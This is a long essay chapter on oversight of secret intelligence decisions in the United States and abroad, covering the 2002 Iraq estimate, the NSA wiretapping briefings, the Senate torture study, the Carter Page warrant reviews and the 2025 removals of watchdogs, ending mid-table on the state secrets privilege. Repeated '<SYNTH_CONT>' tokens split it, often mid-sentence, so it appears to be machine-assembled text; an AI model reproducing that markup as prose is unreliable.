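Legislators who cannot disclose what they hear in briefings can mostly only hint at it. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but they could not say what the interpretation was. People now knew there was something to ask about, but few could guess what it was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

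### The estimate that few members read

Any member of Congress could read the full October 2002 estimate on Iraq, including its dissents, before voting on the war. But they had only three days before the expected vote, and Rockefeller credited Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate committee, with getting the estimate written at all. Members had to read the 90-odd pages in a secure room, and most of their personal staff could not read it for them. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. That figure is fairly credible because it came from the aides who guarded the copies. Some members had also heard oral briefings.

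Graham read the estimate and voted against the war. He also pressed George Tenet to declassify more of what the agencies had said about the danger of an Iraqi attack. In a letter of October 7, Tenet disclosed their view that Iraq seemed for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become less restrained if it thought an American attack inevitable. The public White Paper had left out that condition. The Senate authorized the war four days later by 77 votes to 23, so the disclosure changed few minds, if any. Pressing for declassification is still a useful technique. Graham could not publish the judgment himself, but he knew exactly which one to ask for, and Tenet would have found it awkward to justify keeping it secret when the alarming judgments were already public.

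### Rockefeller's letter

From October 2001 the NSA intercepted international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. A 1978 law had set up a special court to approve this kind of surveillance. *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?* (Lester 2012) describes how the administration bypassed the court and relied on reviews inside the executive branch, including a fresh authorization every 45 days. The administration briefed only a small group of congressional leaders.

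Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one of those briefings on July 17, 2003, and handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, and wrote, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices. emptywheel's *jane harman v jello jay compare and contrast* (2008), a blog post that reproduces the letter, notes that Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, also had trouble with the ban on consulting aides. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes James Risen, a journalist who helped expose the program, as finding no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

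The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. President Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had fully vetted it, but CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported that some of the Democrats who had been briefed denied approving anything. Rockefeller released his letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, called this "a bit disingenuous" and said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller insisted that he had made his concerns known from the start.

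Roberts had a point, because one private letter in two and a half years was a weak protest, and Rockefeller could at least have kept writing. But Rockefeller was right that he could not judge the program alone. In March 2004 the Justice Department's own lawyers, who had the documents and specialist training, decided that part of the program had no adequate legal basis, and the acting attorney general refused to sign the next authorization. A cleared lawyer on the committee's staff might have raised the same objection a year earlier.

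The White House called in eight congressional leaders during that dispute. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that they had agreed the program should continue. Three Democrats who were there, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied this. Gonzales wrote his notes some days after the meeting, and there were no agreed minutes.

Similar arguments followed the briefings on the secret detention program that the CIA began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lester found it unclear how much detail individual legislators had heard, and whether officials had briefed them before or after the harsh interrogations began. In 2009 the CIA released a list of its briefings with four dates for Graham. Graham checked the dates against his daily notebooks and found that three of the four briefings had not happened, which the agency conceded. The list of covert action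 briefings that the White House must now keep would settle an argument over dates, but not one over what officials said. A short summary of each briefing, which both sides could correct within a few days, would prevent many more of these disputes.

### The case for telling fewer people

The executive's main argument for narrow notice is that each extra listener makes a leak more likely. DeVine notes that committee leaders have reportedly accepted a further restriction for this reason. For sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, officials sometimes tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, known as the Gang of Four. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules mention this practice. By contrast, when the president reports a covert action only to the Gang of Eight, the statute requires the president, after 180 days, to open the finding to all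 members of both committees or explain why it has to stay restricted.

Some cases support the executive. In 1980 Canadian diplomats hid six Americans in Tehran, and the CIA smuggled them out disguised as a film crew. Canada made it a condition that the administration not tell Congress beforehand, and a leak could have killed the six. Legislators sometimes leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unreleased draft on the Iran arms sales. President Trump cited the risk of leaks as his reason for not warning Congress of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

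These examples justify secrecy for a rescue or a raid, which is over in days and depends on surprise. They do much less to justify restricting notice of a surveillance program that ran for four years. By 2003 the administration had told NSA technicians, Justice Department lawyers and phone companies about the program, so telling one cleared lawyer for each committee would have added little risk.

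### Six million pages

The strongest American example of legislators checking a secret claim began with the CIA's destruction of videotapes of its interrogations. In March 2009, after staff read cables describing some of what was on the tapes, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole detention program. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so the staff worked in a building the agency leased in Virginia. They went through more than six million pages of cables, emails and memos. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve a report of more than 6,700 pages, and in December 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages.

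The study counted at least 119 detainees, of whom at least 26 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. It found that the interrogations were more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers. For anyone checking a secret justification, the most important part of the study examined whether the interrogations had worked. Officials had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress for years that methods such as waterboarding produced intelligence that saved lives and could not have been obtained otherwise.

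The staff checked the 20 examples of success that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently against the original cables. In some, they found no connection between the success and anything a detainee had said under these methods. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the harsh treatment started. For instance, the agency had credited the program with helping to find Osama bin Laden through his courier. According to the study, the most accurate information about the courier from any CIA detainee came from Hassan Ghul, before the agency used the harsh methods on him.

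The study also printed CIA director Michael Hayden's 2007 testimony to the committee next to the agency's records to show where they conflicted. Officials had been briefing the committee's leaders on the program since 2002, and its other members since the day in September 2006 when Bush announced it to the public. None of those briefings had exposed the errors, because the members had nothing to compare the CIA's account with.

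In its official response, the CIA admitted that it had run the program badly at first, held some people it should not have held and made some inaccurate statements. It denied systematically misleading anyone and maintained that detainees who went through these interrogations had provided useful intelligence. John Brennan, by then the director, said it was "unknowable" whether the interrogation methods were the reason. This gave up the claim officials had used to defend the program, that they knew the methods were responsible.

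Most of the committee's Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009, and they complained that the staff had not interviewed any CIA officers. The Democrats answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical for most of that time, and that they had used transcripts of interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The lack of interviews weakens what the study said about motives, because an officer who sent a misleading memo might have had an innocent explanation. It matters much less to the 20 examples, which usually depended on whether a name or a plot was already in the files on a certain date.

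The CIA and the committee also fought over the computers. The committee's staff had found an internal CIA review among the documents. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, said the review agreed with the study on points the agency was officially disputing. The staff took part of the review to a safe in the Senate. In January 2014 Brennan told Feinstein that CIA personnel had searched the committee's side of the shared network, and the agency's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers. That July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either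 side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

Feinstein's committee won the argument about access but still needed the executive's cooperation to publish. It voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to send the summary of its report for declassification, then negotiated for eight months over what the administration wanted to remove. The full report stayed secret, and in 2015 Richard Burr, the next chairman, asked the agencies to return their copies, which would have left the agencies unable to learn from it.

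### Britain, Canada and Germany

Other parliaments have given their overseers different combinations of powers.

| Committee | Who picks the members | What they may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | Party leaders in the Senate | Material it requests, with "due regard" for sensitive sources | The committee, or the full Senate if the president objects |
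| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from names the prime minister nominates | Most agency information, but usually no current operations; ministers can refuse | The prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) | The government, on the prime minister's recommendation | Most secret material, but no cabinet papers or identities of confidential sources; ministers can refuse some of the rest | The prime minister can order passages removed |
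| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | Files, offices and staff, with exceptions such as protecting sources | Two thirds of the members present can vote to publish an assessment |

The British committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it before the December election, and it came out only after a new committee had formed. Johnson had wanted Chris Grayling to chair that committee, but its members chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day, and the report came out within a week, in July 2020.

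Britain's committee ran its own inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees. It read thousands of documents, but in 2018 it stopped early because Theresa May's government would not let it question the officers involved. The American inquiry also did not question the officers involved, though it had far more documents.

Letting legislators read a secret but not discuss it can cause confusion, as it did in Canada in 2024. The country's committee, NSICOP, reported that some members of Parliament were "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere in politics, but did not publish their names. Two party leaders then read the secret version. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before. Neither could quote the passages behind their reactions. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader,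 declined the clearance because he thought it would gag him. A public inquiry under the judge Marie-Josée Hogue examined the intelligence and reported in January 2025 that it had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament. Cleared legislators can also overstate secret evidence, and in this case their colleagues had no way to detect it.

In Germany, any member of the panel can demand a meeting and a briefing from the government, a right that would help the minority party in the US Congress. But a majority of the Bundestag must elect each member, and in 2025 it rejected the candidates of both the far-right Alternative for Germany and the socialist Left party. Supporters of this rule say it keeps secrets from people who might pass them to hostile states, though it also lets the majority choose which of its opponents are briefed.

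None of the four countries is best on every point. Germany has the strongest rights for individual members, and Britain and Canada give the prime minister the final decision on publication. The United States has the largest staffs, but its oversight depends heavily on which party holds the majority.

### Why legislators look so seldom

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress only seems to neglect oversight. It prefers "fire alarms" to "police patrols", in which it would search agencies' work for trouble itself. Under the fire-alarm approach, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the rules and information they need to complain, and then responds. This takes less of legislators' time, and those who respond get credit for helping someone.

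Waiting for complaints works tolerably well for overseeing an agency that regulates farms or banks, because farmers and bankers notice what the agency does to them. People whose calls the NSA intercepted did not know it. Oversight of secret programs usually depends on a leak, and the major American inquiries mostly followed one: the 1974 newspaper story, the Lebanese magazine that exposed the Iran arms sales, and the reports of the destroyed tapes. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right that legislators prefer to wait for complaints, that preference does the most harm in secret programs.

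In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart, also a political scientist, offers more reasons why legislators don't send out patrols instead. She argues that intelligence oversight wins few votes because it brings little to most members' districts, few organized groups care about it, and members cannot boast about what they do in secret. It also takes years to learn, yet the House limits how long most members may serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did the same until 2004. Separate appropriations committees control most of the money, so agencies have less reason to fear the members who know them best. Her account fits the 2002 estimate well, since no voter would have known which senators read it.

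Voters do care about results. Curlee (2026) writes in *After Good Faith* that nearly three in four voters in the November 2026 midterm elections told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their vote. But they were voting against a war that had gone badly, and there is no sign that they rewarded anyone for asking about the intelligence in time.

Lester is harsher on the legislators. She says that after 2001 they allowed or even encouraged their own ignorance so they could avoid responsibility, and points out that for five years they failed to pass the annual bill authorizing intelligence activities. She also concedes that a few members with small staffs cannot properly supervise 17 agencies doing highly technical work.

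In her later book, *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?*, Lester (2015) goes further and argues that stronger oversight leads to more secrecy. The overseers become part of the system that protects the secrets. They meet in guarded rooms, follow the agencies' rules and depend on the agencies for information. Officials can then answer public critics by saying that Congress knows, as Bush's advisers did in 2005. In a review of the book for the CIA's journal, Manosevitz (2016) objects that Lester relies on high-profile controversies, which give a skewed picture of what the CIA does, and never answers the question in her title.

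Lester's argument is convincing for briefings like those Rockefeller attended, where his presence gave the program some legitimacy but he could tell the public nothing. It fits the detention study poorly, since a committee working in secret brought about one of the largest disclosures in the CIA's history. The committee managed this because its staff had the documents and its majority was willing to fight for publication.

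### The committees in late 2026

The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reports that Republicans gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny while controlling both houses of Congress for the first two years of Trump's second term. Intelligence sharing with Congress broke down after the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of current and former officials in 2025. The committees often split along party lines. In July 2026, for example, the Senate committee approved Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee to succeed Gabbard, by 9 votes to 8 (Sivak and Grinstein, *Clayton inches closer to intelligence chief confirmation vote*, 2026). Some complaints crossed party lines. Roll Call's *Pentagon official’s ‘contemptuous’ briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026) describes a September meeting,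 officially about defense strategy, where the Iran war became a major focus.

Democrats could ask questions during those two years but generally could not issue subpoenas, because the majority controls them. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, complains that Democrats arguing about how to resist Trump paid too little attention to the tools a minority does have. That limit will ease in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee, plans to investigate retaliatory firings, covert operations abroad and the administration's ties to intelligence contractors. Democrats will also run the Senate confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*.

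The administration is already resisting. *The White House's Refusal to Understand What Congress Does* (Inkstick Media, 2026) reports that the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Robert Garcia, another senior House Democrat, that lawmakers could face prosecution if they target officials with "unlawful" subpoenas. *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses* (Bullis, 2026) reports that three members of the House committee lost in the midterms, so the committee will also have to replace some of its experience.

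Himes may find that gaps in the files are the bigger problem. He told Reuters there was evidence that analysts had become hesitant to write about controversial subjects. At least two of the analysts the administration fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted its policy on Venezuela. The Senate's detention study succeeded because CIA officers had written down what they knew at the time, including facts that later embarrassed the agency. If analysts stopped doing that in 2025, the committee will have no written record of their views to subpoena and will have to ask them in person.

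## Giving independent reviewers full access

Legislators who check secret decisions have other work, and their effort often depends on which party is in power. Many governments therefore also appoint reviewers who are neither politicians nor parties to a lawsuit. These reviewers hold security clearances, can demand files and have years to learn the subject. The main reviewers in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands differ in how much control the government has over them and in what happens when they object.

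| Reviewer | Who appoints and can remove them | What they may see | Does their view bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general, one for each major agency | At large agencies, the president with Senate consent; the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one | All the agency's records, though the heads of the CIA and some departments can block an inquiry on security grounds if they tell Congress | No |
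| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president with Senate consent; courts are still deciding whether he needs a reason to remove a member | Secret counterterrorism files, but nothing on covert action | No |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The chief justice picks 11 sitting federal judges for up to seven years; the president cannot remove them | The government's application, and whatever else the judge asks for | Yes |
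| Britain's judicial commissioners | The prime minister appoints current or former senior judges; removing one normally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament | The warrant application; their inspectors can examine the agencies' records | Yes, a minister's warrant needs their approval |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | The cabinet, after the prime minister consults other party leaders; removal only for cause | Anything a department holds, except cabinet secrets | No |
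| Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) | The government, from names put forward by the lower house; removal only on grounds set by law | The minister's request to use a surveillance power | Yes |
| Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | As for the TIB | The services' files and computer systems | On complaints and some hacking operations |

Reviewers with binding powers mostly decide before surveillance starts, based on a request written by the officials who want it approved. Inspectors general, the US Board and NSIRA usually cannot stop anything, but they can read the rest of the file afterwards. The Dutch gave the first job to the TIB and the second to the CTIVD, and have since argued about the balance between them. In 2022 the TIB's technical expert, Bert Hubert, resigned over a bill that moved some checks on hacking operations from before the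 operation to during it. The government wanted its services to act faster against foreign hackers. Under the resulting law, in force since July 2024, the CTIVD can order some of these operations to stop, and the services can appeal.

### Fifty-four plots

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. Officials soon settled on a list of 54 cases, which combined the results of two programs. One was the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long. The other, under Section 702 of the surveillance law, collected the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchanged with Americans. Nobody could tell from the total how much the phone records had contributed.

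The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could find out because its members read classified documents and questioned the agencies in secret briefings. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), by the Board's chairman, describes it as an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. The members found that officials credited the phone records with a part in 12 of the 54 cases, and asked what the records had added beyond what investigators already had or could have obtained another way.

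In January 2014 the Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation", as quoted in ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The Board also found that the program had never directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot, as quoted by Free Government Information, a site run by librarians. The program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

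Officials had also argued that the program could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who called a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board pointed out that the government already had the house's number and could have asked phone companies for calls to it without collecting everybody's records.

Three of the five members, including Patricia Wald, who had earlier served on the WMD Commission, concluded that the program was illegal and should end. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. They thought the program was lawful and the majority's test of its value was too narrow, since a tool can also be useful if it rules out an American link to a foreign plot or is available in an emergency. That is a fair argument for keeping such a program, and a few years without a success are not enough to refute it. But officials had publicly defended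 the program by saying it had already helped stop plots, and the Board could check that claim against the files.

Six months later the same Board reported much more favorably on Section 702. It found that the program had helped to uncover previously unknown plots and suspects, and it judged the core of the program lawful. The contrast makes the finding on phone records more credible, because it shows that the members were willing to support a surveillance program when the evidence was good. It also shows that nearly all the successes came from Section 702, which was not clear from the figure of 54.

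The Board could only make recommendations, and the NSA went on collecting phone records in bulk until November 2015, when a law passed that June took effect. The NSA had kept the records in a database for trained analysts to search, according to a later report by the Board (PCLOB). Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those linked to particular suspects. The report also examined this program, which had cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA had shut it down before the report came out.

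### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court agreed and renewed the order three times in 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reviewed the applications. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application.

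Most of them made the case against Page look stronger. The FBI relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents were paying for. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted important parts of the reports. In the next two renewal applications, the FBI told the court that the source had been "truthful and cooperative" and left out the contradictions. The FBI had also known since before the first application that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the CIA about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. A judge who knew this might have seen those meetings differently. Before the final renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the CIA to say that Page was "not a source".

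Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to open its investigation, and he thought the FBI had enough evidence to open it. He also called the agents' explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two of the four orders had been invalid.

Horowitz then checked whether this case was unusual. Since 2001, FBI rules had required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. His auditors picked 29 other applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find four of the files, and that the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support, an average of about 20 per application.

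These results may be less serious than those of the Page review, although they sound worse. The auditors compared applications with paperwork and did not judge whether the mistakes mattered. When the Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications, it found about 200 errors, considered only a few material and concluded that none undermined the legal basis for the surveillance. The department was checking its own work, so its conclusion should be treated with some caution, but a misspelled name or missing printout is clearly different from hiding a source's contradictions.

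Perfect files would not have prevented the worst of the Page errors either. The rule required agents to support what they wrote, so they could comply fully and still leave out Page's contact with the CIA. To find an omission, a reviewer has to search the material that the agents did not cite. Horowitz's staff did this, but the court could not.

### When a court hears only the government

The surveillance court works ex parte, hearing only the government's side. The target can't take part, because a target who knew about the surveillance would stop using the phone. Between 1979 and 2012 the court received more than 33,900 applications and refused 11. Critics cite this as proof that the judges approve anything. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, answered in 2013 that the court had caused substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications over three months. So the judges and their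 legal staff do ask questions, but they have to come up with them on their own from the government's account of the facts.

The court had renewed the phone records program every few months since 2006 but did not write a full opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. In early 2009 the government admitted that it had misdescribed the program to the court for nearly three years. The NSA was supposed to search the records only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism, but most of the roughly 17,800 numbers on one list it checked against incoming records had never met that standard. Walton, who handled the case, wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He learned of the problem from Justice Department lawyers, and he would probably have kept approving the program if they had not noticed and reported it.

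British judges had a similar experience. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence service, told the investigatory powers commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had been storing intercepted data without the required safeguards. MI5 officials had known of serious problems for years while telling the judicial commissioners that the safeguards were in place. Fulford found that the commissioners had approved warrants on a false basis. Unlike the American judges, the British commissioners have their own inspectors, but the inspectors had missed the problem on earlier visits to MI5. Fulford sent them back to find out how extensive it was.

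In Canada, a published review helped a judge discover that the government had withheld information from him. Richard Mosley of the Federal Court had approved warrants for the country's intelligence service, CSIS, to intercept, from inside Canada, the communications of Canadians who were abroad. In 2013 he read the public annual report of the commissioner who then reviewed Canada's signals intelligence agency. A brief recommendation about what CSIS should tell the court made him suspicious, and he called the government's lawyers back. He found that CSIS had deliberately kept from him its plan to ask foreign agencies to help with the interception. NSIRA took over that commissioner's reviews in 2019, and it can follow an operation from one agency to another, which its predecessors could not.

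All these courts depended on officials to be candid with them. A judge can demand an oath and punish a lie once it is discovered, but someone else has to discover it. In the Canadian case, that person was a reviewer with access to another agency's files.

### Outside advisers to the surveillance court

The law that ended bulk collection in 2015 also gave the surveillance court a group of security-cleared outside lawyers and technical experts. A judge who faces a new or significant question of law must appoint one of them as an adviser (amicus curiae, or "friend of the court") unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser can argue for privacy or explain a technology but, unlike special advocates in other countries, does not represent the target.

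Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued in 2015 that the FBI should not be free to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages in ordinary criminal cases. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed, but he ordered the government to report certain cases in which FBI staff had read the results of such searches. In 2018 the court's advisers argued that the FBI was breaking a new law by not keeping separate records of its searches for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, a higher court upheld him in 2019, and the FBI had to change its procedures.

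Both disputes were about rules, and advisers have less to offer when the problem is a missing fact. John Bates, a former presiding judge, warned in 2014 that an advocate who could not speak to the target or investigate independently would add little to ordinary cases, and that officials might become less frank with the court. The Page applications seem to support his first point. No judge appointed an adviser for them, and an adviser who read only the applications would not have learned of the contradictions in the FBI's interview notes. An adviser might still have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency, and a false answer would have been easier to punish than an omission.

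In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to involve advisers in more cases, including sensitive ones about political campaigns, and to give them more access to documents, but the bill never became law. Outsiders can't tell how often advisers change a result, because they can read only the few opinions the government has declassified. Those opinions are good evidence that advisers sometimes win legal arguments, but they provide almost no evidence about whether advisers catch factual mistakes.

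The court also cannot publicize its objections without the executive's help. On March 17, 2026, it renewed the government's permission to use Section 702 until March 2027, with a ruling that reportedly criticized how officials had used the program. The permission remained in force even though, as Masnick and Cushing describe on the technology blog Techdirt, the statute behind it lapsed in June. The law required the government to declassify the ruling by mid-September, but it missed the deadline, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of hiding its own misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the text in November, when it was 72 days overdue, according to Rijo (2026) in *US surveillance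 ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to renew the law while most of its members and all of their voters were unable to discuss what the judge had found.

### The removals of 2025

Presidents have dismissed inspectors general before. Ronald Reagan removed all of them on taking office in 1981, though he later rehired several. In 2020 Trump fired Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump and Ukraine. Trump said only that he had lost confidence in him. A 2008 law already required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and their reasons for removing an inspector general. In 2022 Congress responded to such vague explanations by demanding a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by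 Law & Crime.

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump removed 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their computers and building passes. Eight of them, including the Defense Department's, sued. While they waited for a ruling, Trump nominated replacements, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department.

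GovExec (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes, ruling in September 2025, thought it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. If she had, he could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. She left open whether they could claim other remedies, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a related one. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions. A rule that requires only notice and reasons may make a president explain himself, but a court that enforces it 18 months late cannot restore an investigation that stopped in the meantime.

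The removals immediately limited what the privacy Board could do. The Board is meant to have five members from both parties, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In January 2025 the White House told the Board's Democratic members to resign or be dismissed. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused and lost their posts, and the chair was already due to leave. This left one Republican, too few for a quorum. Staff could continue work the Board had already approved, but the Board could not open or close a project. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their lawsuit that this was the purpose of the removals, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

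Their case came before Reggie Walton, the judge who had discovered in 2009 how badly the NSA had misinformed him. In May 2025 he ordered their reinstatement. His opinion (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) describes the Board as an independent, nonpartisan group of experts, and he inferred from its role that Congress had meant to protect its members from dismissal without cause. On July 1 an appeals panel suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, D.C. Circuit, 2025) because it thought the government would probably win, since the statute contains no clear limit on removal.

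That dispute is about whether Congress protected members from removal at will in 2007, when it took the Board out of the White House and made it a separate agency. Congress deleted a line saying that members served at the president's pleasure, but did not replace it. The Justice Department argued that Congress would not have created such a protection without saying so (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Eleven legislators replied that the purpose of the change was to make the Board independent of the White House (MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025)). The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court. It still seemed undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the dismissed members.

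### The argument for presidential control

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not require the president to have a reason for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone else who uses that power does so on his behalf, and he must be able to dismiss them. The dissenters answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887. They also asked why the Court had protected the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in another decision that day.

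The majority's argument has some force for reviewers of secret decisions. An inspector general can read an agency's most sensitive files and occupy its staff for months, and may be wrong, partisan or careless with secrets. Voters cannot remove a bad inspector directly, but they can remove a president who tolerates one. The president is also responsible for protecting secrets, and so has a reason to want trusted people reading them.

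The argument is weaker for the Board than for a regulator. In *Slaughter*, the majority wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out an instruction from Congress "against private parties", for example by making rules or suing a company. The Board only reads files, writes reports and gives advice, and the president can ignore all of it. The election argument is also weak here, because voters can't tell what a dismissed reviewer would have found. Courts haven't settled how far the ruling reaches. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that on November 17 an appeals panel was considering removals at two little-known boards.

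Congress could still write protections that do not depend on limiting the president's power to remove officials. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which prevent an agency from acting when too few members are in office. Such rules might restrain a president who wanted to use a regulator aggressively, but they would weaken a watchdog, as the Board's experience shows. A watchdog needs a rule that lets any remaining member open an inquiry and publish the result. Congress could also assign more of the work to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. Intelligence agencies have resisted its audits for decades, so Congress would have to give it a clear right to their files.

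## Challenging a claim of secrecy in court: the state secrets privilege

Someone harmed by a secret decision can also sue. Unlike most watchdogs, a court can order officials to produce documents and make the government pay if it has broken the law. The government may respond by claiming the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. Judges made this rule themselves, and its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case about a plane crash.

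### What the judge has to decide

*The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a guide for Congress, explains how the government claims the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then make a formal written claim. The Supreme Court meant this requirement to stop officials from using the privilege lightly, but any department head willing to sign a statement can meet it. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, so if evidence in a lawsuit between two companies might expose a secret, the government has to join the case to protect it.

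The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security. Later courts have applied the same test to intelligence and diplomacy. The government has to satisfy the judge, since accepting its claim without any proof would let a party to the case decide what evidence the court hears. But a judge who demands full proof may expose the secret.

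The Supreme Court compromised by making the depth of the judge's inquiry depend on how much the other side needs the evidence. Suppose an engineer is injured in a secret laboratory and wants its safety log. If three colleagues saw the accident and can testify, the judge may accept a sworn statement that the log is too sensitive to release. If the log is the only evidence, the judge should ask for more than a sworn statement and may read the log in camera (in private). But a judge who is already satisfied by the sworn statement should not look at the log, even in private.

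The engineer's need for the log matters only at this stage. Once the judge accepts the claim, the privilege is absolute, unlike the protection courts give to a company's trade secrets. The engineer cannot have the log even if the case cannot be won without it.

The case may then continue on the remaining evidence. Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which judges end it instead:

| Why the case ends | Example |
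|---|---|
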